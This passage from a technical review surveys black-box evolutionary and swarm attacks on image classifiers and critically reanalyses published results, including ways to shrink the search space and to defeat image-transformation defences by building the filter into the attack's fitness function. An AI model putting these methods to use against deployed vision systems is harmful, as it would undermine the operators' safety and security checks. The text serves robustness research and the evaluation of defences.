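The multiplication in the last term is done separately for each pixel value, and $\xi_n$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The noise is proportional to the distance from the consensus point, so particles farther away explore more widely. Roith and colleagues set $\tau = 1.3$ and $\lambda = \sigma = 1$. A particle at 0.50 with a consensus point at 0.55 therefore moves to 0.565 on average, slightly past the consensus, with a standard deviation of 0.057. They used 50 particles but sent only 10 of them to the classifier in each round, which saves queries.

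The link to evolution strategies takes two changes. First, choose $\lambda = 1/\tau$, so that every particle lands directly on the consensus point before the noise is added. Second, give all particles the same amount of noise, $\tilde\sigma$, whatever their distance. The swarm has now become a single point with random samples around it, and that point moves by

$$c \leftarrow c + \tilde\sigma\, \frac{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(c + \tilde\sigma \xi_n)}\, \xi_n}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(c + \tilde\sigma \xi_n)}} .$$

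Riedl and colleagues introduced this version under the name consensus hopping. Natural evolution strategies (NES) use almost the same formula, but weight each random direction $\xi_n$ by its fitness instead of an exponential, and divide by the number of samples instead of the sum of the weights.

Roith and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent to first order. If $f$ is smooth, the number of samples is infinite and the parameters have the right scale, both take a step of size $\tau$ along the gradient of $f$, with an error of order $\tau^{3/2}$. Whether the convergence result also holds for a finite number of samples is still open.

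The experiments are consistent with the theory. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.05, NES needed 1,823 queries on average and consensus hopping needed 1,833, and both succeeded on every image. The full consensus-based method, the swarm from which Roith and colleagues derived consensus hopping, also succeeded on every image but needed only 494 queries on average, with a median of 310. The theorem doesn't explain that gap because it covers only the hopping version.

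### Where the consensus swarm works and where it fails

In untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, the consensus swarm again beat NES. It reduced the average number of queries in successful attacks from 1,044 to 250 on ResNet-50 and from 729 to 140 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was 10, which is a single batch of particles, so for half of the images success depended mostly on the starting positions rather than on the swarm forming a consensus.

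Targeted attacks on ImageNet are a harder test. Each had up to 100,000 queries, and the means below include the failed runs.

| Network | Failures, consensus / NES | Median queries, consensus / NES | Mean queries, consensus / NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 3.5% / 1.7% | 7,800 / 7,651 | 16,185 / 10,452 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9% / 0.8% | 3,730 / 5,305 | 6,330 / 5,971 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 2,239 / 4,234 | 3,595 / 4,668 |

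Roith and colleagues call the consensus swarm's performance in this setting unsatisfactory, which is harsher than their numbers justify. On VGG-16 it needed fewer queries than NES by either average, and on ResNet-50 its median was lower. It finishes quickly on many images but takes extremely long on a few. It is plainly worse than NES only on InceptionV3.

They don't claim to fully explain this, but a toy problem with two input values gives a hint. In that problem, the points with the target label formed a small region at the very edge of the permitted area. A weighted average of particles inside the area can't lie further out than the particles, so the drift tends to pull the swarm inwards. The shrinking noise may add to the problem. Once all the particles have the same value for a pixel, the noise for that pixel is zero and its value can't change, whereas NES keeps sampling with the same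 spread.

The swarm failed more clearly on ImageNet when Roith and colleagues built the perturbation from smooth waves, using the discrete cosine transform, and limited its L2 size to 3. Its success rate was 99.8% on CIFAR-10 but 19.6% on ImageNet with InceptionV3, compared with 68.7% for NES. SimBA, a simple search that adds or subtracts one wave at a time, reached 86.9% when they re-ran it and 97.8% in its original paper.

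They then changed the swarm's noise so that each particle also varied one wave at a time, and the success rate on InceptionV3 rose to 59.1%. A similar change worked even better with squares of constant colour, the pattern from the Square Attack. The swarm failed on 20.9% of images when its particles searched over the sizes and positions of 50 squares. When the noise consisted of random squares, it failed on 1.2% and used 227 queries per success. The Square Attack, which keeps a single candidate, did slightly better, failing on 0.3% and using 197 queries per success.

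After such a change, each particle might just be running its own random search. Roith and colleagues tested this by switching off the drift towards the consensus point. In 50 attacks, the version with drift needed fewer queries on average, so the particles do gain something from each other. But the choice of noise mattered far more than the choice of swarm.

In one-pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, the swarm also matched differential evolution almost exactly, with 11.0% against 11.1% on VGG-16 and 15.0% against 15.4% on AlexNet. On a handwritten-digit network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples to make it robust, the swarm lowered accuracy to 88.53%, while a standard gradient attack lowered it only to 89.62%. The swarm used up to a million queries per image, so this result is better evidence that gradient attacks get stuck than that the swarm is efficient.

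### Swarms with two objectives

All the swarm attacks above use a single fitness score. AdversarialPSO and mFI-PSO add the size of the perturbation to that score with a fixed weight, so neither produces a Pareto front.

The standard equations use the swarm's best position, $g$, but a multi-objective swarm has no single best position when several candidates are on the Pareto front. *A Metaheuristic Framework for Optimized HAPS-Aided Localization in Urban Areas* (2026), which concerns positioning with high-altitude platforms and not images, describes the usual solution. The program keeps the current front in an archive, and each particle follows a leader from that archive instead of $g$.

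To choose a leader, the program lays a grid over the objectives and counts the archive members in each cell. It then picks a cell at random, favoring cells with fewer members, and takes a leader from it, which steers particles toward the sparse parts of the front. For example, if three cells hold eight, three and one members, and the odds are inversely proportional to these counts, the member that is alone in its cell leads 69% of the time, and the eight that share a cell lead 9% of the time in total.

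The same paper warns that the grid works poorly when one objective takes only discrete values, because the candidates occupy too few cells. An attack that uses the number of changed pixels as an objective could have this problem if it changes only a handful.

There is little evidence that anyone has attacked image classifiers with an archive-based swarm. The well-documented multi-objective attacks on images use evolutionary algorithms instead. Wang and colleagues' 2021 attack on ImageNet images chooses parents by layer and spacing, much as NSGA-II does, and the variants that Bartlett and colleagues compared all make new candidates by differential evolution. So there is no sound basis yet for saying whether an archive-based swarm would do better or worse than these evolutionary attacks.

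A leader from a cell with few solutions near the unchanged image could also pull particles away from misclassified images. Restricting the archive to misclassified images would prevent this, but the swarm would then need an ordinary single-objective search to find the first one.

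## Cutting the number of variables for large images

A search that gives every colour value its own variable has 3,072 variables on a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 on an ImageNet image at 224×224. With 10,000 queries, that is about three per variable on the small image and one per 15 variables on the large one. Several attacks therefore describe the perturbation with fewer numbers. This rules out some perturbations, so an attack can fail on an image where a less restricted search would have succeeded.

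### Why independent pixels scale badly

Suppose a small perturbation lowers the true class's margin by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$ and $g_i$ is its sensitivity. If all $n$ values are equally sensitive, the best perturbation within an L∞ bound of ε moves each value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total reduction of $n\,\varepsilon\,|g|$. With random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the typical effect is only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,|g|$.

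Random noise therefore achieves about 1/55 of the possible effect on a CIFAR-10 image and 1/388 on the ImageNet image. A population search usually starts from such noise, and each score shows only the total effect of all the changes. On the larger image, the search starts further from the best perturbation and has 49 times as many directions to get right. (This doesn't settle which dataset is easier to attack, because the best perturbation may also be stronger on the larger image.)

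### Tiles that share one value

The simplest way to cut the number of variables is to change all the pixels in a small square by the same amount. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in 2018 because the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. Qiu and colleagues did the same when they enlarged a 32×32 perturbation to fit a 224×224 image. QuEry Attack's square mutations also change neighbouring pixels together, but the squares can be placed anywhere and can overlap, so they don't follow a fixed grid.

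Giving every pixel in a tile the same change weakens the attack when the pixels' sensitivities differ in sign. If four pixels have sensitivities of 5, 4, 3 and −6, separate changes can lower the margin by 18ε, but a shared change can lower it by only 6ε. If all four had the same sign, a shared change would work as well as separate ones. *You Only Query Once* (2021) likewise notes that coarse tiles make the search easier and faster, but that their rigid structure may lower the success rate.

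Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, combined tiles with several evolution strategies. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images that InceptionV3 labelled correctly, with a bound of 0.05 (12.75/255) and up to 10,000 queries per image. A 50×50 grid gives tiles about six pixels wide on a 299×299 image. With one value per tile and colour channel, there are 7,500 variables instead of 268,203.

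| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, 50×50 tiles | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |
| Parsimonious attack | 98.4% | 702 | 222 |
| Bandits, 50×50 tiles | 95.1% | 995 | 249 |
| Differential evolution, 50×50 tiles | 76.0% | 699 | 149 |
| Random search, 50×50 tiles | 38.2% | 527 | 5 |

The parsimonious attack, by Moon and colleagues, was the strongest earlier rival. It moves each value to one end of its permitted range. Against it, CMA-ES gained 0.8 percentage points and saved 72 queries on average, but its median was 37 queries higher. (The query figures evidently cover successful attacks only, since random search failed on most images and still has a median of 5.)

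In targeted attacks, CMA-ES and the parsimonious attack both succeeded on all 1,000 images, averaging 6,662 and 7,184 queries respectively. At a bound of 2.55/255, CMA-ES lost its advantage in success rate, reaching 80.4% compared with 80.3% for the parsimonious attack.

These figures compare whole attacks, so they don't measure what tiling itself contributes. Meunier and colleagues didn't run their strategies on ImageNet without tiles. Tiling alone isn't enough, because differential evolution and random search used the same grid and did much worse. Tiling also makes full CMA-ES practical, as it did for Qiu and colleagues. In targeted attacks, the full version succeeded every time, while the diagonal version succeeded 94.0% of the time.

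Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random draw, with each tile shifted up or down by ε, often fools a network without any search. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every noise level they tried. In the simple model above, if the pixels in a 6×6 tile all have the same sensitivity, random tile noise moves the margin six times as far as random pixel noise, which may help explain why tiles work so well.

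Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows what coarse tiles can hide. They attacked 1,000 images on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, with a bound of 8/256 and up to 20,000 queries:

| Grid | CMA-ES success | Mean queries | Diagonal CMA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 30.4% | 363 | 30.5% |
| 20×20 | 40.2% | 1,676 | 31.3% |
| 32×32 (every pixel separate) | 40.2% | 2,311 | 34.7% |

Using only the 10×10 grid would have missed about a quarter of the images on which CMA-ES can fool this network. The 20×20 grid lost no successes and used 27% fewer queries than searching over separate pixels. The low mean of 363 queries can indicate a limited search as well as an efficient one, because when nearly all the successes come in the first few hundred of 20,000 queries, the search has probably exhausted the changes its tiles allow.

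### A few frequency patterns, reused across the image

A tile can't contain stripes or fine texture because all of its pixels change equally. The frequency method that Suzuki and colleagues designed for large images allows texture but lets many parts of the image share it. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. A candidate has two parts: a few alteration patterns, each of which lists a change for every coefficient in a block, and a whole number for each block of the image. To build the perturbed image, the program goes through these steps:

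1. It transforms every block into its coefficients.
2. It reads the block's number. A 0 leaves the block alone, and a 3, for example, selects the third pattern.
3. It adds the selected pattern to the block's coefficients.
4. It converts the result back to pixels and sends the image to the classifier.

For example, a pattern might add 40 to one coefficient of an 8×8 block. The transform preserves L2 size under the standard scaling, so this adds a wave to the block with a root-mean-square change of 5 steps per pixel.

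For a 224×224 image, Suzuki and colleagues report 848 variables with one pattern, 1,104 with five and 1,424 with ten. These totals are consistent with 8×8 blocks. The image has 784 such blocks, each with one variable for its choice of pattern, and each pattern adds 64 coefficients.

They compared this with a direct search that is also tiled. It changes the brightness of each 3×3 block, which takes 5,625 variables, 27 times fewer than changing every value separately. Both versions used MOEA/D to minimise the probability of the correct class and the size of the change. The target was VGG16, and the image was a photograph of a tabby cat.

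| Search | Variables | New top label | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5,625 | envelope | 13.6% |
| Frequency, 1 pattern | 848 | jigsaw puzzle | 76.4% |
| Frequency, 5 patterns | 1,104 | purse | 20.8% |
| Frequency, 10 patterns | 1,424 | coyote | 35.2% |

Suzuki and colleagues counted five similar labels as correct: tiger cat, Egyptian cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat and lynx. This makes the test stricter than usual. VGG16 gave the original photograph 60.8% for "tabby" and 30.4% for "tiger cat", and a swap between those two would have counted as a success under the ordinary definition.

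All four searches fooled the network. The ten-pattern search gave a less conspicuous change than the others, including the smallest search. With only one pattern, every altered block receives the same texture, which may explain the label "jigsaw puzzle". The evidence is weak because it comes from one photograph and one selected candidate per search, and the size of the changes is not reported. Other candidates from the same fronts might have looked better or worse.

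The frequency method fooled VGG16 on five more images. The model classified an airliner as an aircraft carrier with a score of 94.9%, and an electric guitar as a newt with 19.7%. Two of the five successes are less clear. Classifying a tiger cat as a leopard counts as an error only because the list of acceptable labels for that image includes lynx but not leopard. The model also classified a promontory as an alp, although "cliff" and "valley" would have counted as correct. Anyone who groups labels this way should fix the groups before the attack and report the success rate with and without them.

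The method can't use more textures than it has patterns, and every texture has to line up with the grid of blocks. Each pattern has 64 coefficients, with no separate values for red, green and blue, so the method can't find an attack that depends on a shift in colour. A frequency representation also doesn't guarantee success on large images, since the consensus swarm failed on most ImageNet images when it used cosine waves.

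### Searching only where the classifier looks

Another way to reduce the number of variables is to leave most of the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues' attention-guided attack, LMOA, uses class activation mapping, which marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a predicted class. Computing the map requires access to a network's internals, so they used a substitute network, SqueezeNet. LMOA can change only the pixels with non-zero values on the map.

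The search algorithm, MOEA/PSL, reduces the problem further. Each candidate has one list marking which values change and another giving the amounts. Two small neural networks learn compressed versions of these lists from the best candidates found so far. The program can then do crossover and mutation on the compressed lists and expand the results. The search also starts with perturbations at a fifth of their normal strength, which favours faint changes.

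With 10,000 queries per image, LMOA lowered ResNet-101's accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images from 77.1% to 0%, and Inception-v3's from 78.4% to 0%. The only limit on the size of the change was the valid range of pixel values, so the 0% accuracies mean little without the average L2 sizes of the changes, which were 3.96 for ResNet-101 and 4.06 for Inception-v3.

Those sizes are hard to compare with those of the other attacks in the same experiment. Wang and colleagues report an L2 size of 0.036 for Boundary Attack, a label-only method, on ResNet-101. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size could change only 84 of the 150,528 values by one 8-bit step each. Such small changes seem very unlikely to have cut accuracy to 30%, so the two attacks' sizes are probably on different scales.

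*PICA*, the companion attack by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), uses the same kind of map, then keeps only every second pixel of the marked region, like the black squares of a chessboard. They reason that changing two neighbouring pixels is redundant because their values are similar. PICA then runs ordinary NSGA-II for 10,000 queries. On 100 ImageNet images, it lowered accuracy from 85% to 0% on ResNet-101 and from 83% to 2% on Inception-v3.

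Tiling also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, but it changes them all with one variable, which seems better. If two neighbours are equally sensitive, a search that can change only one of them has to change it twice as much for the same effect, which increases the L2 size by 41%. Yet in a test on one photograph, PICA's perturbation was fainter with the chessboard than without it. The chessboard may have made the search easier by enough to outweigh this increase, but one photograph can't establish that. Each paper's evidence that the attention map helps is also a single photograph.

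A search limited to the marked region will miss any weakness in the background, or in a region that matters to the target network but not to SqueezeNet. Wang and colleagues say that LMOA isn't sensitive to the choice of substitute, but they give no figures. A fair test of either attack would also compare it with attacks that use the substitute's gradients.

### Does multi-objective search fail on large images?

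Wang and colleagues justify LMOA by claiming that Suzuki and colleagues' search works on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, but gets worse as the number of variables rises. Both 2021 papers ran that earlier search on ImageNet. The table gives the number of correctly labelled images.

| Images and network | Before attack | After earlier search | After LMOA or PICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 images, ResNet-101 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
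| 30 images, Inception-v3 | 26 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 images, ResNet-101 | 85 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 images, Inception-v3 | 83 | 18 | 2 |

The earlier search still fooled between 78% and 93% of the images, assuming that no image went from a wrong label to a right one. It left more visible noise than the new attacks in the pictures that both papers show. The results therefore support the claim that the earlier search is worse than LMOA and PICA on ImageNet, but they don't show that larger images made it worse.

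Showing that would require results on small images, and neither paper attacks CIFAR-10. The original CIFAR-10 experiments used a single image, so there is no success rate to compare with, and the trade-off search on that image had about ten times as many queries as LMOA and PICA. Both papers also describe the earlier search as dividing the image into blocks. This appears to be the direct version, not the frequency version that Suzuki and colleagues developed for large images.

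LMOA and PICA may have searched more variables than the earlier attack, yet they found fainter perturbations. If the earlier search used 3×3 brightness blocks, it had 5,625 variables on ResNet-101. LMOA would have fewer only if the marked region covered less than 3.7% of the image, and PICA only if it covered less than 7.5%. The regions were probably larger than that, since every non-zero value on the map counts toward them. Other explanations for the fainter perturbations include the choice of region, LMOA's weak starting perturbations, and the use of single-pixel changes, which are harder to see than changes to whole blocks.

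NSGA-II's poor results were the argument for LMOA's specialised algorithm, yet PICA uses NSGA-II and reports good results after only halving the number of pixels. PICA gives no average L2 size, so readers can't tell how much fainter its perturbations were.

An easy way to test the claim would be to run the earlier search with 100,000 queries on the same ImageNet images. If the visible noise largely disappears, the earlier search had too few queries. If it remains, the blocks or the algorithm are more likely to be the cause.

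### Searching the inputs of an image generator

A generative model can cut the number of variables much further, because it turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a complete image. This list need not grow with the image. Dong and colleagues consider evolutionary search particularly useful when a valid change must satisfy semantic or structural constraints. A generator enforces some of these constraints, because it can only produce images of the kind it has learned to make.

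In their July 2025 paper, Nesmachnow and Toutouh evolved latent vectors of 100 numbers for MNIST digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. They told the generator which class to draw and counted an image as an attack if the classifier gave it another label. They didn't alter existing photographs, so there is no original image and no perturbation to measure. The better of their two fitness functions was

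$$f_2 = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + 1 - p_k ,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class scores and $p_k$ is the score of the class the generator was asked to draw. Higher values are better.

This function gives high scores to uncertain predictions as well as wrong ones. If the generator draws an airplane and the classifier gives 0.50 to "airplane" and 0.49 to "bird", the label is correct but the fitness is 1.49. A confident mistake, with 0.97 for "bird" and 0.01 each for "cat" and "airplane", has a fitness of only 1.03. A tester who mainly wants wrong labels would do better with the margin.

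The headline rates of 35% for digits and 75% for objects are shares of all the images generated during the searches, not attack success rates in the usual sense. A search that finds one misclassified image and then produces hundreds of near-copies raises the share with each copy. The search still found 1,698 attacks for the digit 9, compared with 108,399 for the digit 3.

With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary algorithm found 2.99 million attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier, 36% more than the 2.19 million found by a simpler local search. Nesmachnow and Toutouh didn't report how often random latent vectors cause errors, so it's unclear how much either search improves on random sampling.

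The paper says that people could correctly recognise all the generated images, but it doesn't describe how anyone checked millions of them. If the generator draws a bird when asked for an airplane, the classifier's answer "bird" counts as a successful attack even though it is correct. A tester should show a random sample of the images counted as successful attacks to people who don't know the intended class. The paper has no ImageNet experiment, so it doesn't show that the method works on large images.

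Latent search can also start from a given photograph. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains a second network to find the latent vector that best reproduces the photograph. The attack then samples random vectors at a growing distance from that point until the label changes, and returns the closest vector that changed it. The reproduction is never perfect, so a tester has to check that the classifier labels it correctly before the search begins. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) applied latent search to 128×128 images, but with gradients instead of evolution.

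The most recent ImageNet results come from a search over written instructions. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) had a language model propose edits to the background, weather or materials, which an image editor then carried out. The program kept edits that reduced the margin and combined them. With at most 100 queries per image, it succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight networks. The two highest rates were on networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

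This latent search isn't evolutionary and doesn't bound the perturbation, so its success rates aren't comparable with those for tiles. The results do show that a network can resist small pixel changes and still fail under larger, natural-looking ones. A failed latent search is weak evidence that a network resists pixel attacks, because the generator may be unable to reproduce the faint noise that fools the network.

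### Finding what a restriction has hidden

When a restricted attack fails, the image may be robust within the bound, the search may have run out of queries, or no successful perturbation may fit the restriction. To tell the last two cases apart, a tester can rerun the search twice on the failed images with the same number of queries, once with the old restriction and once with a looser one. The rerun with the old restriction shows how many attacks succeed just from a new random start.

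Halving the side of each tile is a convenient way to make a grid less restrictive, because the finer grid can still produce every perturbation the coarse one could. For frequency patterns, the tester can add patterns, give each colour its own coefficients, or shift the grid by half a block. For an attention map, the most informative second run uses only the pixels the map excluded. A latent search needs an ordinary pixel search run alongside it.

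A tester with the network's weights can separate the causes more directly by running a gradient attack with and without the tiles. If it succeeds only without them, the tiles are probably the problem. But other attacks can succeed more often than a gradient attack. On the CIFAR-10 network that Meunier and colleagues attacked, a standard gradient attack had a success rate of 36%, compared with 40.2% for CMA-ES and 42% for the parsimonious attack, so an image should count as vulnerable if any attack within the bound fools the network.

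The extra runs need not take much compute. If the attack on that network succeeded with the 20×20 grid on every image where it succeeded with the 10×10 grid, it also succeeded on about 14% of the images where the 10×10 grid failed. Running the 20×20 grid on 20 of those failures, chosen at random, would have had a 95% chance of at least one success.

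## Testing the search against image-transformation defences

Some systems process every image before classifying it, to try to remove any adversarial perturbation. They may compress the image as a JPEG, round its colours, blur it, or resize it by a random amount. Whether this works depends heavily on how it is tested. In one experiment, a filter undid 87 of 90 finished attacks. When the search accounted for the filter from the start, it succeeded on 87 of the same 90 combinations of image and target.

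### What each transformation does to a perturbation

Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. With three bits there are eight levels, about 36 steps apart. If a perturbation adds 6 steps to every value, most values still round to the same level, but about one in six crosses a rounding boundary and jumps a whole level. After rounding, fewer values change, but each changes by about six times as much. The average change is still 6 steps, but the L2 size is about two and a half times as large, so rounding can make a perturbation stronger.

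JPEG compression uses the discrete cosine transform to split each 8×8 block of an image into waves, then rounds the strength of each wave, with coarser rounding for fine waves than for broad ones. At quality 70, under the standard table for brightness, the strength of the finest wave is rounded to a multiple of 59, and that of one of the broadest to a multiple of 7. Suppose a perturbation adds 20 to both strengths in a flat part of the image, where they start at zero. The fine wave's strength is rounded back to 0 and the broad wave's to 21.

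Some search patterns survive JPEG compression better than others. If an attack randomly raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel in a flat block by 6 steps, each of the block's 64 waves gets a typical strength of 6, and compression removes most of them. Vertical stripes with the same 6-step changes use only eight waves, each with a typical strength of 17, and seven of the eight survive. The stripes that QuEry Attack starts from are therefore a good choice against JPEG, although they were chosen for a different reason.

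Smoothing replaces each pixel value with the average or median of a small window around it. Averaging over 5×5 pixels shrinks independent random changes to a fifth of their size, but it doesn't affect the inside of a tile that is wider than the window. The same window removes much more detail from a small image, because five pixels are 16% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image and 2% of the width of a 224×224 image.

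Random resizing blends neighbouring pixels and shifts the perturbation off its original pixel grid. If the attack changes neighbouring columns by +6 and −6, and the new grid falls halfway between them, the two changes cancel. Resizing weakens broad tiles only at their edges. Xie and colleagues proposed a related defence in 2017, which adds a random border of zeros around the image so that the attacker can't predict where each pixel will end up.

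### Why hiding the gradient isn't enough

Rounding colour values stops an attacker who simply computes the gradient, because a tiny change to a value nearly always leaves the rounded value the same. The network's output then doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. Alzantot and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Athalye and colleagues, who found that seven of nine recent defences relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or random. An attacker with the network's weights can still get a usable gradient by applying the transformation when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient.

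A population search doesn't use gradients, so it needs no workaround when an image transformation hides them. The attacker doesn't have to know which defence is in place, because every query passes through it.

Rounding can still slow a search that uses very small mutations, because many candidates will have identical scores. With eight levels, moving one value by one step changes the rounded image only about once in 36 tries. Changing many values at once, or a few values by larger amounts, mostly avoids this problem.

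Alzantot and colleagues also claim that black-box attacks that estimate the gradient can't be applied directly to such defences. This is reasonable for ZOO, which tests one value at a time, but probably too strong for attacks like NES that shift every value together, since on a large image some values will nearly always cross a boundary. The only such attack they tested was ZOO, which succeeded on 8% of ImageNet images behind bit-depth reduction and on none behind JPEG. But ZOO succeeded on only 18% with no defence, so the defences could not have lowered its success rate by much.

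### Filtering an image after the attack

A defence looks strongest when its filter is tested on adversarial images made against the undefended classifier. Chitic ran this test in *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, using an evolutionary attack on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 images. The attack made small changes to many pixels, and the classifier had to give the chosen target label a score of at least 0.95. With one original image per class and nine target labels for each, the attack produced 90 adversarial images.

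| Filter | Originals that lost their correct label (of 10) | Attacks that kept the target label (of 90) | Attacks that still changed the label (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 4 | 16 | 48 |
| Gaussian blur | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Median | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Sharpening | 1 | 86 | 86 |
| Sharpening, then median | 0 | 3 | 11 |

The last column compares each filtered adversarial image with its filtered original, so it doesn't count errors caused by the filter alone as successful attacks.

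Sharpening hardly helped, which makes sense because it amplifies fine detail, including the perturbation. The median filter removed almost every attack, even though the classifier had been very confident in the wrong labels. Combining the two worked about as well and left all ten originals with their correct labels. Ten images are too few to show that the combination is harmless, though. A filter that caused the classifier to mislabel a quarter of all clean images would still leave all ten correctly labelled about 6% of the time.

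In *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Liu, DiValentin and colleagues (2024) evaluated 33 transformations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used gradient attacks rather than evolutionary ones and measured detection rather than accuracy. Their system classifies each image before and after the transformation and flags it as adversarial if the two outputs differ substantially, so it misses perturbations whose effect survives the transformation.

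Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019 that defenders combine about five randomly chosen transformations. Liu and colleagues found this unreliable. Against PGD, a strong gradient attack that takes many small steps, 9% of the combinations they tried on an ImageNet network detected none of the adversarial images, and 32% detected fewer than half. Some of these weak combinations had five or more transformations.

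Choosing the transformations for their individual strength worked much better. On CIFAR-10, Wiener, mean and median filters were among the strongest and colour rounding was among the weakest. When Liu and colleagues combined three strong transformations, detection was 100% in 65 of 70 CIFAR-10 results and between 96% and 98% in the other five. They report similar results on ImageNet.

These results are weak evidence of a nearly perfect defence. Their tabulated detection rates for CIFAR-10 are all fractions with a denominator of 29, 33 or 37, so each probably comes from about 30 images. Detecting 33 out of 33 attacks is compatible with missing up to 9% in the long run. They also give no false-alarm rate, and a system that flagged every image would also detect 100% of attacks. In Chitic's experiment, Gaussian blur changed the label of four of the ten clean images, so this kind of detector would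 probably flag those four.

The final test of the strong combinations also left out BPDA, the only attack in the study that Liu and colleagues describe as designed to get past transformations. The other attacks have no built-in way to account for a transformation, so high detection rates against them mostly show how well the defence works when the attacker doesn't know about it.

### Putting the filter inside the search

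Chitic then built the filter into the attack's fitness function, which added the target's score on the plain image to its score on a filtered copy and subtracted a small penalty for L2 size. The filter was sharpening followed by median filtering, the combination that had undone 87 of the 90 earlier attacks. An attack now counted as a success only if both scores reached 0.95.

The new search ran ten times on each of the same 90 combinations. It succeeded at least once on 87 of them and in 862 of the 900 runs. The original search, which ignored the filter, had succeeded in 869. On a larger set of 4,500 attacks, with 50 originals per class, the success rate fell from 98% to 88%. The filter therefore protects some images, but far fewer than the test on finished attacks suggested.

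It also increases the number of queries the attack needs. Of the 83 combinations where both searches succeeded in every run, 80 needed 1.12 to 3.87 times as many generations. Each candidate is now classified twice instead of once, so these attacks needed about 2.2 to 7.7 times as many queries. With 160 candidates per generation, the class averages of 1,250 to 2,404 generations mean roughly 400,000 to 770,000 queries per attack, far more than most attacks in this field use.

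The 88% probably understates the risk for a system that filters every image. An attack on that system only needs to produce a wrong label after filtering, so a tester could drop the condition on the plain image and halve the number of queries. The tester also wouldn't need to require a score of 0.95.

The double condition is a much better match for the kind of detector that Liu and colleagues tested. That detector compares the outputs before and after a transformation, and Chitic's attack produces images that get the same confident wrong label both times. Liu and colleagues' strongest combinations use other filters, so the 88% can't be applied to them directly. But a detection rate near 100% against attacks designed without the detector is weak evidence that it would catch a search that includes it.

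Chitic's attack requires knowledge of the filter because it computes the filtered copy itself. Knowing one filter helps only partly with others. Of the images built to survive the combined filter, 83% to 89% also survived the median and sharpening filters separately, depending on the filter and on whether the image had to keep its target label. When any wrong label counted, 56% survived colour inversion and only 23% survived Gaussian blur. A defender who secretly changes filters can therefore stop many images prepared in advance, but not an attacker who keeps querying the new version.

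### QuEry Attack against three fixed defences

Lapid and colleagues let QuEry Attack query the defended classifier directly, which is how a black-box attacker would meet it. They attacked Inception-v3 behind JPEG compression at quality 70, bit-depth reduction to three bits, and smoothing with a window of five. At a bound of 6/255 they got these success rates and median queries:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries |
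|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 428 | 99.5% | 276 |
| JPEG | 93.5% | 287 | 99.5% | 311 |
| Bit depth | 96.0% | 72 | 99.5% | 145 |
| Smoothing | 99.0% | 6 | 99.5% | 144 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack did better against every defence than against no defence, partly because it had a larger query budget. Attacks on undefended models were allowed at most 42,000 queries, while attacks on defended models used 70 candidates for 1,200 generations, or 84,000 queries. (Lapid and colleagues give the total as 82,000 and say the budget was unchanged, which is true only for ImageNet.) The longer search may have succeeded on some images for which 42,000 queries were not enough.

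The tests also used different images, because Lapid and colleagues applied the defence first, then kept only the images that the classifier still labelled correctly. All the success rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that each test used 200 images, with replacements for any that the classifier mislabelled after the defence was applied. This selection is sensible for measuring attack success, since an image that is already misclassified doesn't need attacking. But it means that the rows don't compare the same images with and without a defence, or show how many clean images the classifier mislabelled because of the defence.

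With 200 images, the gap between 91.0% and 93.5% is five images, which could easily be chance. The ImageNet results for JPEG show the same kind of noise. The success rate was 97.5% at a bound of 12/255, lower than the 99.5% at 6/255, even though any adversarial image that meets the tighter bound also meets the looser one.

With smoothing, the median dropped from 428 queries to 6. Neither luck nor the query budget can explain this, and both medians are so far below the limit that doubling it would make no difference. For at least half of the images, a few of the random starting stripes were enough. The most likely explanation is that a window of five blurs a 32×32 image so much that the classifier only just gets it right, so almost any further change alters the label. Lapid and colleagues say that they chose settings that wouldn't be destructive, but they don't report the defended classifier's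 accuracy on clean images.

On ImageNet, both tests had the same budget, and the success rate stayed the same under all three defences. JPEG raised the median number of queries by 13%. The other two defences roughly halved it.

### GenAttack against bit depth and JPEG

For GenAttack, which is targeted, Alzantot and colleagues report the following success rates and median queries, counting queries only for successful attacks:

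| Defence | Bound | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.75/255 | 96.5%, 804 queries | 100%, 11,081 queries |
| Bit depth | 12.75/255 | 93%, 2,796 queries | 95%, 16,301 queries |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 38.25/255 | 88%, 3,541 queries | 89%, 23,822 queries |

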